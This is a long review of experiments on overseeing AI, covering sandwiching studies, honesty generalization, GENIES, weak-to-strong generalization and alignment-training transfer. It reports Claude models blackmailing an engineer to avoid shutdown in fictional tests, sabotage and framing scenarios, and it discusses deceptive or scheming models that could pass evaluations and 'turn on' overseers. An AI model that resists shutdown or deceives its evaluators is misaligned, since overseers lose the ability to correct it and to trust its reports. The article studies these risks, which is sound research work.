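On average, a person using the model closed a little over half the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and a little under two thirds on QuALITY. The expert figures are only a rough ceiling, because no experts took part. The MMLU figure is a guess at how a committee of specialists would perform, and the QuALITY figure comes from people without a time limit.

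Participants developed sensible ways of questioning the model. Some asked about each option as a true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time so the model couldn't simply stay consistent with its earlier answer. On QuALITY they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story. But they could not reliably tell when to trust the result, and were often sure of wrong answers. When the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

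The experiment also left out much of Cotra's design. Participants talked to the model, but nobody trained it on their judgments. They also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which of their strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues thought the questions were too varied for this to teach anyone the material, and accuracy barely rose between the first and second halves of the work. But they acknowledged that showing the answers removed a central difficulty, since people overseeing a superhuman system would have to work out for themselves when a method was reliable.

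They gave six reasons not to conclude that chatting with a model would be enough to oversee more capable systems. One was that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had to some extent been trained to do the task. This is close to a condition Yudkowsky had asked authors to state. The other five don't mention how well the model could predict human psychology, or how much optimization had gone into persuading people.

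### Did the participants catch the model's errors?

An aided person can outperform both the model and an unaided person without ever detecting a false claim, by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answers to the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the 2022 data and found signs of this. On MMLU, aided participants were significantly less likely to be right when the conversation went beyond one exchange, and the same pattern appeared in a replication. This evidence is only suggestive, since people presumably talk longer about questions they find hard.

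A rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could account for the whole MMLU gain. Suppose unaided people either know an answer or guess among the four options. To score 57.2% they must know about 43% of the answers, because 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 0.57. If they then accept the model's answer to everything else, and it is right 57.2% of the time there too, they will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, close to the 75.4% that participants scored. The assumptions are generous to the strategy, because people can't always tell which answers they know, and the model probably does worse on the questions they find hard. The same calculation for QuALITY gives about 72%, below the 76.8% observed, which makes sense if looking up quotations helped people catch errors.

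It matters which explanation is right, because the simple strategy stops helping once the model knows everything its overseers know. Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions on subjects most people knew little about. The subjects were contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two options, and the model answered three quarters of the questions correctly.

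In their first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to a version of GPT-3.5. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people using the model would be more accurate than the model alone, but they were less accurate. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every answer the model gave when asked directly. Half of the participants had also read model-written arguments for both options. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, although those participants did better on the questions the model got wrong.

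Participants did sometimes catch errors. In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer after the model first gave a wrong one. In 20 of these, the model switched to the correct answer by itself. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, or they put the answer together from several lines of questioning, or both. Recchia and colleagues noted that looking for contradictions would probably not work against a competent deceiver or a model whose false beliefs were consistent.

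The second study gave people much more opportunity to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always correct, and then had about 20 minutes for online research. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. The researchers again predicted an improvement and did not find one. People with the list scored 73%, and people without it scored 74%. Ten others who did the research with no AI help averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than any of the 106.

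After their research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since people had already seen the answer and may have gained confidence whenever they found support for any of its claims. The failure of the list of suggested questions is harder to interpret, because legal, medical and Lojban experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction. Better questions might have helped. The preregistrations make the failed predictions easy to identify, but the paper gives no probabilities for them.

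### How close anyone came to Yudkowsky's version

These studies meet several of Yudkowsky's conditions. The participants were easy to fool, more knowledgeable people had established the right answers, and the models were too weak to defeat that check. There is no sign that the models were planning around a later inspection. The same is true of the British study in which lay people asked chatbots about medical scenarios.

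None of these studies trained a model to mislead its overseers. Human raters had rewarded Anthropic's assistant for being helpful, which may have taught it to sound convincing, but nobody had rewarded it for persuading these participants of wrong answers. In the 2025 freelancer study, GPT-4 argued for whichever answer it thought correct. Recchia and colleagues say they did not train it to convince its evaluator, as a stricter version of the set-up would. So people missed errors that, as far as anyone knows, no system was trying to hide. This is discouraging for simple oversight methods, but it is weak evidence about what would happen under the pressure that concerned Yudkowsky.

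The 2026 work on ordering software, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, moved closer to Cotra's original design in another respect. It has experts judge how well the requirements the model writes match what the user wanted, instead of relying on an answer key. But it deals with users who can't fully express what they want, rather than a model that might deceive them.

Recchia and colleagues also tried to use participants' work to improve a model. They trained GPT-4o on 72 records of research by the two most accurate participants, but it did no better than when they simply asked it the questions. In the first study, they had offered a bonus to anyone whose conversation strategy raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by ten percentage points when the model imitated it. Nobody earned the bonus, although one person came within about a tenth of a point.

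To run Yudkowsky's version, researchers could train two copies of a model to win lay people's approval for medical answers, using the oversight method on only one. Doctors not involved in the training would then count, once, the wrong answers that lay people had approved. If the copy trained without the method didn't fool people often, the test would be too easy to be informative. Debate experiments do part of this by assigning one side a wrong answer to defend, but most sandwiching studies have relied on a model's ordinary mistakes.

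### Who responded to the results

In 2022, Cotra published an essay arguing that naive training methods would probably lead to an AI takeover. When a reader asked in the discussion whether she had given up on sandwiching, she answered that she was "still fairly optimistic". She explained that the essay deliberately considered simple strategies. Careful versions of debate or amplification might make a significant difference, she said, and researchers could test them through sandwiching. The essay appeared a few months before the paper by Bowman and colleagues, and her answer did not refer to any experimental result.

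Late in 2022, a commenter who was more pessimistic than Cotra wrote that there had been little sandwiching work in the 20 months since her proposal, while many people were fine-tuning models with human feedback for other purposes. The commenter mentioned the work of Bowman's group as the main follow-up but drew no conclusion from its findings. Yudkowsky, Hubinger and Wentworth do not appear to have said publicly whether the 2022 or 2025 results changed their views. Wentworth's forecast is unresolved because nobody has shown a method that brings non-experts up to expert level across domains.

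An optimistic essay written after Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024 argues that each generation of aligned models can help to align the next. It says that "the sandwiching paper" tested this step by having weak humans and AIs supervise a stronger misaligned model, and that it "worked wonderfully". If this refers to the 2022 experiment, it greatly overstates the result. Bowman and colleagues called their model misaligned only in the sense that it knew more than its direct answers showed, and the experiment did not make the model any less misaligned.

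## Honesty on questions nobody can check: forecasts of 2021 and later tests

The sandwiching studies tested whether people could catch a model's errors. Another hope is that they won't need to, because a model trained to answer honestly where people can check will also do so where they can't. In July 2021, four months after the exchange over Cotra's draft, Christiano proposed testing this on existing models in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. The proposal describes how a good result should affect pessimists' views and how a bad one should affect optimists' views. It is the closest known thing in this dispute to an advance statement of what should change minds on both sides.

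### The French experiment

A model like GPT-3 learns to predict both English and French text, with few translations in its training data. To predict French well, it has to learn much of what French sentences mean. Christiano wanted to train such a model to answer questions in English about French sentences, using trainers who know no French. They can use a textbook to check its answers about grammar and a dictionary to check its answers about word meanings, but they can't tell whether a sentence sounds angry or sad. So they train the model only on grammar and definitions, and bilingual speakers then grade its answers about tone.

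| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

A tick marks something training has selected for, and the question mark shows what the experiment measures. Christiano credited this way of thinking to John Schulman, who had suggested in a talk that models may generalize more readily when they only have to fill gaps in such a grid. The top row matters because the model already uses tone to predict the next word. If it answers questions about tone badly, the likely problem is that it has the information but doesn't report it.

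Models usually generalize better from a thousand categories of examples than from three, but Christiano wanted only three to five because he thought the real problem has few. It includes questions people answer quickly, questions they answer after careful thought, questions where careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis would catch, and questions they never get right. Training can cover all but the last group. Researchers could also divide the categories by language, subject or difficulty, for instance by training on sentences at school reading levels and testing at college level. A model may do worse on tone than on grammar simply because tone is harder, so he recommended testing two models on the same category, one trained on it and one not.

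Christiano guessed that this basic version would fail. He thought it much more likely to work with an extra row:

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives plausible answers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

Suppose someone asks whether the writer of a French sentence is angry or sad, and the model replies that *en colère* means "angry". A trainer who knows no French can see that this is the wrong kind of answer and penalize it. Trainers can also penalize answers that fit badly with the sentence's literal meaning or with the model's other answers about the same phrase. A model that passes these checks either tells the truth about tone or has learned to make things up convincingly. Because training also required it to be accurate about grammar and definitions, telling the truth about everything may be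 the easiest thing for it to learn.

### What the results were supposed to change

Christiano wrote that if systems learned to make up convincing answers without becoming honest, this would be "a real challenge to the most optimistic views about alignment", and he expected it to convince some machine learning researchers. If honesty carried over to kinds of knowledge left out of the training, that "should eventually start making pessimists lighten up". He anticipated that an optimist might dismiss a failure by saying that stronger models generalize better, but he would be relatively sceptical of that argument because the experiment uses subjects that the model already understands.

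These statements are mostly about other people. Christiano's own worry was what he called the instrumental policy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. He believed this would eventually be a severe problem but didn't expect it in systems like GPT-3, so neither good nor bad results from those systems would much change his estimate of how severe it will become. Good results would make him think the instrumental policy was the main remaining reason for pessimism about generalization, and bad results would reveal more ordinary problems that people could start studying.

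He put the chance of a strong positive result at "maybe ~50%". He didn't say which version he meant, but he expected the basic one to fail, so the figure probably refers to the version with plausibility training.

He also gave a reason to discount a success. Honest answers to questions about French are closer to text the model has already seen than convincing nonsense is, so honesty may be easier to learn here than on subjects no human understands. He suggested following up a success by taking a model that plays a game such as StarCraft but has never read about it, and training it to explain what is happening. He was less concerned that questions about tone might be a poor stand-in for questions beyond human ability. He raised these doubts beforehand, so they were not invented to explain away a success. They also mean that a success in French alone would not have required a pessimist to change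 their mind much.

In the comments, Christiano was more specific about what would change his mind. He said he would update a lot if he saw a language model do anything even slightly like reasoning from a wish to win at training to what its evaluators would reward. A reader had wondered whether models might learn to reason about what serves their goals before they developed a simple motive to please their evaluators. Christiano offered to bet against this "(very) strongly", but the reader felt too unsure and declined.

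### A rival forecast, and no agreed threshold

Jonathan Uesato, a machine learning researcher, replied that he expected a negative result and roughly put its probability at over 80%. If he and Christiano meant the same thing by success, the experiment would have been an unusually good test of their views, because a success would have been at least two and a half times as likely on Christiano's forecast as on Uesato's.

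However, they didn't settle what success meant. Uesato thought the model would very plausibly get some of the tone questions right and impress many people. He also thought it would almost certainly give some plausible but wrong answers, and that it would give more of them than a model trained directly on tone. He was inclined to call that a negative result, but acknowledged that others might not. Christiano answered that a method meant to work at any level of capability had to meet an ambitious threshold, something like "reflects everything the system knows".

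Another commenter proposed a hypothetical result in which 10% of answers are incoherent however the model is trained. A model trained on correct answers about tone gives coherent but wrong answers another 10% of the time, and a model trained only to be coherent about tone does so 17% of the time. The first model is therefore right 80% of the time and the second 73%, or 91% as often. Christiano said he would tentatively call this result negative, though he cared more about how such a gap changed with model size. Someone with a lower threshold for success could publish the same result as evidence that honesty mostly carries over.

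The gap wouldn't be a clean measure of honesty either, because, as the commenter pointed out, training on correct answers about tone also teaches the model more about tone and what people mean by the word. Christiano hoped that coherence training could supply much of this knowledge. For example, it could have the model explain what contributes to the tone of English sentences, and people who know no French can judge those explanations.

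Christiano and Uesato disagreed about how much plausibility training would help. Uesato thought it would make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct, which could hide the problem. Christiano thought that as trainers added checks, fewer dishonest ways of answering would pass them all, until answering honestly might be the easiest remaining option to learn. Uesato objected that a model could be coherent and wrong to any degree, so the checks would still leave a continuous range between complete honesty and frequent error. Christiano replied that staying coherent takes a lot of work and basically requires understanding what people mean.

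Christiano thought it more than 50% likely that, if the combination worked, either plausibility training or generalization from the other categories would have worked alone. Uesato gave plausibility training alone less than a 1% chance, because researchers who rewarded models for answers that looked good had often got answers that were good only in appearance. Christiano said those cases didn't include serious checks, such as asking several questions about a text and comparing the answers, and Uesato conceded that nobody had "really tried".

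Christiano did agree with Uesato's suggestion that a negative result would count against optimism about generalization but not against optimism about scalable oversight. Uesato described the first as the hope that training on checkable questions will carry over to the rest. The second is the view that people will rarely have to depend on answers they can't check, because models can summarize the arguments on both sides of a hard question or break it into parts that people can judge.

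Uesato was more optimistic about oversight than Christiano, who thought it would be inadequate in some cases and whose approach therefore depended more on generalization. A failed experiment would have left Uesato's plan intact but undermined the generalization Christiano expected to need. It would not have shown whether debate or amplification works.

### GENIES: 69 tests of what carries over

Two years later, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, studied a large collection of such gaps between training and testing. They trained reward models, which read two responses to an instruction and choose the better one. Each of their 69 tests pairs a source, the kind of example used in training, with a target that the model meets only in the test. They measured success with a ratio they call elicitation:

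elicitation = accuracy after training on the source / accuracy after training on the target

Unlike the PGR, this ratio doesn't subtract a baseline. A model that guesses between two responses scores about 50% if the denominator is close to 1, as it was in most of the tests.

The models did well in most tests where source and target were simply far apart. After training on Python programming problems, LLaMA-30B, an older open model from Meta, reached 87% elicitation on questions about US history. Training on ordinary Python gave 96% on problems in an altered version of the language. The average for tests of this kind was 85%, but guessing gives about half, so this is only around 70% of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

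The other tests were designed to expose particular mistakes, and reward models averaged 53% on them, little better than guessing. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without using all capitals, even though using them would earn the responder $100. Reward models often rated the all-capitals response higher. They also gave higher ratings to common human misconceptions, and to accurate answers when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones.

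Clymer and colleagues compared the trained model's choices with the choices it made before this training, when it picked whichever response it assigned a higher probability as text. Across the tests, the trained model agreed with those earlier choices 70% of the time but was right only 66% of the time, so it was better at predicting which response looked like ordinary text than which one followed the instruction.

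Clymer and colleagues suspect that training favors features that are common in internet text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, though they call their evidence weak. Another possible explanation is that the models learned during training that probable text tends to be correct. But models trained on sources where this rule worked well were only slightly more likely to repeat the untrained model's mistakes.

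This result supports Christiano's main doubt about his own experiment. Reward models did well when the right answer resembled text they had already learned from and badly when it didn't, and honest answers about French tone would resemble such text. Even if the French experiment succeeded, the follow-up he proposed would be needed before the result could reassure anyone about subjects no human has written about.

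Larger models did better when source and target were merely far apart, but on average they did no better on the tests designed to expose mistakes. This is some evidence against the optimistic view that scale will solve the problem. However, the largest model had only about ten times as many parameters as the smallest, and all of them are now old and small.

The GENIES results fit Uesato's forecast, since models trained on the source fell well short on average of models trained on the target. But they do little to decide between him and Christiano. GENIES didn't include plausibility training, so it is closest to the basic version that both expected to fail. It also didn't meet Christiano's condition for troubling the optimists, which was that systems learn to make up convincing answers, because its models only chose between answers that others had written. The models' preference for popular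 misconceptions looks like telling people what they want to hear, but if the cause is resemblance to internet text, it is one of the more ordinary problems Christiano expected to find first.

Clymer and colleagues also tried other ways of training the models, and compared them on 15 especially difficult tests. The best, mass mean shift, takes the difference between the model's average internal activity on good and bad responses and uses it to judge new ones. It achieved a quarter of the possible improvement over the untrained model, compared with a twelfth for a standard form of fine-tuning. On six of the 15 tests, it was still close to guessing or worse. These figures make generalization look worse than it usually was, because the researchers chose tests on which standard fine-tuning did poorly.

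### From easy questions to hard ones

Six of the GENIES tests trained models on easy examples and tested them on hard ones, where a task counted as harder if fewer English speakers could evaluate it. Clymer and colleagues offer this as an analogy for instructions that nobody can evaluate. Christiano had recommended a split by difficulty to anyone who doubted that tone was a good stand-in.

After training on easy Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles used in intelligence tests, LLaMA-30B scored 75% on much harder ones, where guessing between the two answers would score 50%. This is good evidence that something it learned carried over to the harder puzzles, but it is still a negative result by Uesato's standard. On general instructions and programming, standard fine-tuning generalized poorly enough from easy to hard tasks that Clymer and colleagues included both among their 15 difficult tests.

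Even the hard questions had answers that some people know. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do well on every task they used by imitating human judgment, so a method that succeeds on those tasks might fail when there is no good human judgment to imitate. They suggest using tasks where models already outperform people, such as predicting the next word of a text. Experimenters would have the correct answers, but a model that had only learned to judge as people do would get many of them wrong. The weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues don't test this, because they vary the quality of the training labels rather than whether people could judge the task.

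These averages are also limited as evidence of safety. If developers train a second model to score well with a reward model, the second model may find and exploit the cases where the reward model is wrong. The reward model would then have to generalize well in the worst case, and even the 96% result on altered Python doesn't show that it does.

### Does alignment training carry over?

Several studies in 2026 tested whether training a model to behave well in one kind of situation makes it behave well in another. People could judge the behaviour in both situations, so these studies don't test honesty on questions people can't check. But they show that what a model learns can depend heavily on details of its training data.

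*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) begins with fictional tests in which Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this happened mainly because the safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat, and good behaviour in conversation had not carried over to situations where the models used tools and acted by themselves. Uesato expected this sort of failure, although this case concerns actions rather than answers.

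The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of test, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Behaving well in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics in the responses | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
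| More of the same, with the reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% or less |

The last row is the best evidence for optimism about generalization in any of these studies. The model was trained only on conversations in which it advised other people, but this changed what it did when it faced a dilemma itself. The wording of the advice mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without this step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, almost as often as with no additional training.

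Training on scenarios like the tests lowered misbehaviour in those tests but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. A developer who looked only at the test scores could easily conclude that the model had become safe. Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their data on the three tests, so the low scores of the best versions may partly reflect that selection. The audits are a better guide, and the model trained on advice also did best in them.

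One of their findings is closer to Christiano's question. After training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers depending on whether someone asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Nobody has a verified account of what a model believes, so there is no simple way to tell which answer is honest.

Some of the models' reasoning also resembles what the reader in 2021 worried about. Models that chose blackmail often wrote that they had to prevent their shutdown because it would stop them from achieving their goal. But the scenario had given them that goal, and they weren't trying to do well in training, so these examples don't meet the condition that Christiano said would change his mind.

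Researchers at OpenAI got less encouraging results from training a model on stories and articles about AI. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), they trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose to behave well, a second copy on the same number in which AIs behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then received the same training in reasoning, without any safety training.

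On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order. The kind of documents made little difference in most of the conversation tests, and all three copies did about equally well on average in tests where they acted as agents. On a set of difficult moral questions, both copies given documents beat the one given none, and the copy given documents about badly behaved AIs did best. Without that copy, the researchers might have concluded that the good examples had improved the answers, when any documents about AI alignment may have had that effect.

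Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents. In one experiment, material about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The two results are compatible because the studies used different documents and different later training. OpenAI tested only one published collection of documents, and its researchers remain hopeful about others.

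Earlier training can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing how they should behave, then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which description they had been trained on. The equivalent in Christiano's grid would be training two models on the same answers about grammar and definitions and finding that only one became honest about tone. Anyone running the French experiment now would also have to vary the earlier training to tell whether a good result came from training on the questions people had checked.

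## Weak-to-strong generalization: what its authors said it could not show

Christiano's experiment would have trained a model on correct answers to some kinds of question and tested it on another kind. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues on OpenAI's Superalignment team published an experiment that instead trained strong models on labels that were often wrong. OpenAI had set up the team that July to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. The researchers described at length how their experiment might mislead and ran small tests of two of the problems, but they said much less about what result would count against the approach.

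### Results on three groups of tasks

The supervisors and students were all models from the GPT-4 family, and OpenAI had used about ten million times as much computing power to train the largest as the smallest. Before the experiment, the models had been trained only to predict text. Burns and colleagues use "GPT-2-level supervisor" to mean a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself.

The models worked on 22 standard language tasks, converted into yes-or-no questions, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets. They also had to find the best move in chess puzzles and predict which of two chatbot responses people had preferred, as reward models do in RLHF.

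The table gives the PGR, or share of the gap closed, for each group. Plain training simply has the student match the supervisor's labels.

| Tasks | Plain training | With the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Language (median of 22) | About 25% with the smallest supervisor and largest student; often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
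| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; sometimes above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Not reported |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | No improvement; no figure given |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, although plain training rewards a student only for agreeing with its supervisor. The researchers checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, which could have led them to choose methods that happened to score well on those tests. The language results are partly protected from this because the researchers kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

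Results were worse on chess puzzles. For a given supervisor, the PGR fell as the student grew, and some students with very weak supervisors played worse than the same model with no training on puzzles. Bootstrapping improved the chess results. In this method, a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises a larger one still. It gave only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling.

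Reward modelling is the task closest to the purpose of the research, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student on the conversations without showing it which responses people preferred. The PGR reached 30 to 40% when they also stopped training when accuracy peaked, but they called this cheating because finding the peak requires the correct answers.

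### How the confidence loss works

In machine learning, a loss is a number that measures how far a model's predictions are from their targets, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. In plain training, the target is the supervisor's label. The confidence loss replaces it with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict

The student gives a probability that the answer is yes, and the method converts this into a verdict of yes (1) or no (0), with the cut-off chosen so that half of each batch of examples counts as yes. The weight α starts at zero, so at first the student learns only from the supervisor. Over the first fifth of training, α rises to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

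Suppose the supervisor gives a 0.70 probability of yes and the student gives 0.20, which falls below the cut-off. Plain training would pull the student up towards 0.70. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.175, so the student becomes slightly more confident in its disagreement.

This works if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor; otherwise, the method reinforces the student's mistakes. Burns and Pavel Izmailov, presenting the work in February 2024, said that two or three of the 22 language tasks got worse. With smaller students, the method also did slightly worse than plain training. The cut-off assumes that half of the answers are yes, which was true because the researchers had balanced the datasets. They said this was practical only for tasks with a few possible answers, which excludes chess moves and most of what people ask of a chatbot.

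### Future models may be better at copying human errors

With unlimited data, plain training would produce a perfect copy of the supervisor and a PGR of zero. The students picked up some of their supervisors' errors. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, even before the first pass through the data was complete. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which Izmailov said the team had not expected at all.

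Burns and colleagues wrote that their results could look better than they should, because the supervisor in their experiment may have been unusually hard to imitate. Language models have had little practice at predicting what small language models will say, but they have read an enormous amount of human writing. A superhuman model might know exactly how a human rater would judge an answer, including the rater's mistakes, and learn to give that judgment instead of its own.

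"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested an extreme case of imitation by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question, so that the student could easily copy it. The effect nearly disappeared, with average PGR on language tasks falling from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. Human raters won't write their verdicts into the question, so it is still unclear how close a superhuman model would come to this extreme.

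A more gradual test would train several copies of a student to predict the supervisor's answers on unrelated tasks, giving each copy a different amount of practice, and then run the usual experiment on each. If the PGR fell steadily as the copies got better at prediction, the problem would be serious even for students that predict the supervisor imperfectly. Burns and colleagues suggested another check, having children of about eight supervise the strongest models. If the children's labels gave a much lower PGR than equally accurate labels from a small model, a likely reason would be that the strong models were copying the children.

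The labels would have to match in more than accuracy, though. In a simplified experiment on science questions, the student hardly improved on a supervisor whose errors it could reproduce exactly, but improved a great deal on one that made the same number of errors at random. So knowing that human raters are right 80% of the time would not be enough to predict how well a model will learn from them.

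### The right answers may already be in the training data

The student models' pretraining data also included a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks. Simple science questions, for example, appear all over the internet. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might be things no human has ever written down, and these may be harder to draw out.

One reader who commented on the paper when it appeared thought this explained much of the result. The reader pointed out that the largest models performed well with only a few worked examples in the prompt. On many of the language tasks, they did about as well this way as after fine-tuning on correct labels. If a model needs so little help, the weak supervisor may do little more than tell it which task to perform.

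Burns and colleagues had a partial answer in an experiment with images. Their students were vision models that had learned from unlabeled pictures. The supervisor, an older model called AlexNet, correctly identified the object in 56.6% of pictures. The better student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so it recovered about 42% of the performance gap (PGR). A weaker student recovered 58% of a smaller gap. So the effect doesn't depend on having seen the answers. But objects in photographs are easy to see, and people chose the categories because they find them natural.

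A high PGR on familiar tasks and a low one on tasks where the model knows more than anyone has written would be evidence that this problem matters. Researchers could take a game-playing system that taught itself to play better than any person, fine-tune it on an average player's judgments of positions, and score it against a still stronger program. The chess puzzles slightly resemble this test, since the training data contained the moves that good players had made rather than the best ones. The falling PGR in chess fits the worry, but the chess task also required a move instead of a yes or no, so it is hard to know what caused the difference.

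Another chess experiment trained models on correct labels, but only for easy puzzles, much as people might be able to judge only a model's simpler work. The models improved on average, but on puzzles rated above 2,000, roughly the level of a strong club player, they did no better than without puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse.

### What a high score leaves untested

The experiments measured accuracy on a fixed set of questions, so they did not test whether a chatbot trained with the reward model would learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper, wrote in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023) that the team had not yet studied how well its models would withstand this. It would be worrying if a chatbot's score kept rising while its real quality fell, and if this happened sooner than with an equally accurate reward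 model trained on correct labels.

An appendix to the paper lists further assumptions behind the alignment plan, including that a model that has only learned to predict text will be highly intelligent but won't have long-term goals or deceive anyone. The experiment cannot support this assumption, because a deceptive model could also score well and so appear trustworthy.

Leike, who helped run the experiment, raised the same difficulty. When people apply the method to questions they can't check, they take what he called a "leap of faith", and he expected superhuman models to understand when this was happening. He thought it "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us". This concern is close to the theorists' main objection. Leike didn't favor taking the leap, and suggested using weak-to-strong training for other purposes, such as checking models trained by scalable oversight.

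### What would have discouraged the team

Burns and colleagues named one discouraging outcome. In an appendix on how to study the problem, they wrote that if their findings were never useful with existing models, this would be evidence that they were "not on the right track". Their example of usefulness was making GPT-4 follow instructions well with only GPT-3-level supervision, but they set no deadline. They also said that usefulness today would be far from enough to show that the method works for superintelligence.

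In a talk a few days before the paper came out, Burns set the harder goal of using only GPT-2, and no people, to align GPT-4 as well as it was already aligned. He thought this would be "a huge milestone", although not a solution. He gave no probability of success and did not say what he would conclude if nobody managed it. He also didn't forecast the result of the basic experiment, but said he had conflicting intuitions about it because deep learning often generalizes surprisingly well but also fails in many ways.

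When someone asked how anyone would know that a model had generalized as its supervisors intended, Burns said researchers might measure whether the labels fit several ways of generalizing that make very different predictions. If they do, he said, people probably shouldn't trust the result. One could check this without an answer key by training several students on the same labels and comparing their answers to new questions. Disagreement would be a clear warning, but agreement would be weaker evidence because every student might have learned to say what the supervisor would say.

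In February 2024, Burns was asked which tasks would convince him that good behaviour carries over from weak supervision. He mentioned telling true statements from false ones, judging whether a response follows instructions, and recognising unsafe code. He thought experiments would have to show which was easiest, and he did not name a score on any of them that would convince him.

The team's most pessimistic conclusion was about ordinary RLHF. In the introduction to the first version of the paper, Burns and colleagues wrote that RLHF without improvements "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models". In the version they published at a conference in 2024, they changed "will likely" to "may", although the PGRs were the same. Even the people who ran the experiment found it hard to say how much a PGR of 10% should count against a method.

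### Responses at publication

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, said in *AI #43* (2023) that he was underwhelmed by and highly sceptical of the path OpenAI was taking, but that the new concreteness gave him more hope that its flaws would be found early enough to correct. This gives a sceptic a reason to welcome an experiment whatever its result, but no way to tell which result would reveal a flaw.

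In the appendix, Burns and colleagues also assumed that people need not settle hard questions about human values before they can align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. A commenter objected that the AI researcher would probably have to answer such questions itself. The commenter thought that getting good philosophy out of it would then be a very difficult case of weak-to-strong generalization, and didn't see how anyone would know whether it had worked. Another reader suggested that people might avoid the problem by using the system only for uncontroversial goals, such as extending lives or making money.

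Measuring PGR could not resolve this objection, because it requires correct labels, and nobody has those for unsolved philosophical questions. Four of the 22 language tasks involve ethics, but they have answer keys because they cover cases where people mostly agree. A high score on them suggests that a model can learn common moral judgments from a weak supervisor, but it is little evidence about whether the model would improve on those judgments where they are mistaken.

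In Leike's account, the plan depends heavily on this handover to an AI researcher. He wanted methods that work for models trained with up to about 10,000 times as much computing power as a human-level one, a target he called a rough educated guess. He guessed that plain weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of ten, and that another factor of 10 to 100 would come from judging work being easier than doing it. Scalable oversight or other techniques would have to supply the rest. Superintelligence would be at least a million times beyond that target, and he left it to the automated researchers. So a sceptic who expected the method to fail only with superintelligence could accept every success Leike was aiming for.

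The most specific proposal for a test came from researchers sympathetic to the work. *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which Ansh Radhakrishnan wrote with help from three others, separates two cases. If models aren't scheming against their overseers, sandwiching experiments can compare the methods directly. If models may be scheming, the paper proposes that one team train copies of the model to undermine the method and another team show that the method still works with those copies.

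He thought this second test would probably be too harsh on many weak-to-strong methods. For example, some analyse a model's internal workings, which the attackers could shape in ways a real schemer probably couldn't. A pass would therefore be impressive, but a failure might only mean that the attackers had an unrealistic advantage. But he gave no threshold for passing, and he was unsure how anyone could become confident that these methods would work on scheming models. When the paper appeared, no outright sceptic seems to have named a result that would have impressed them.

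### Later work on when the effect occurs

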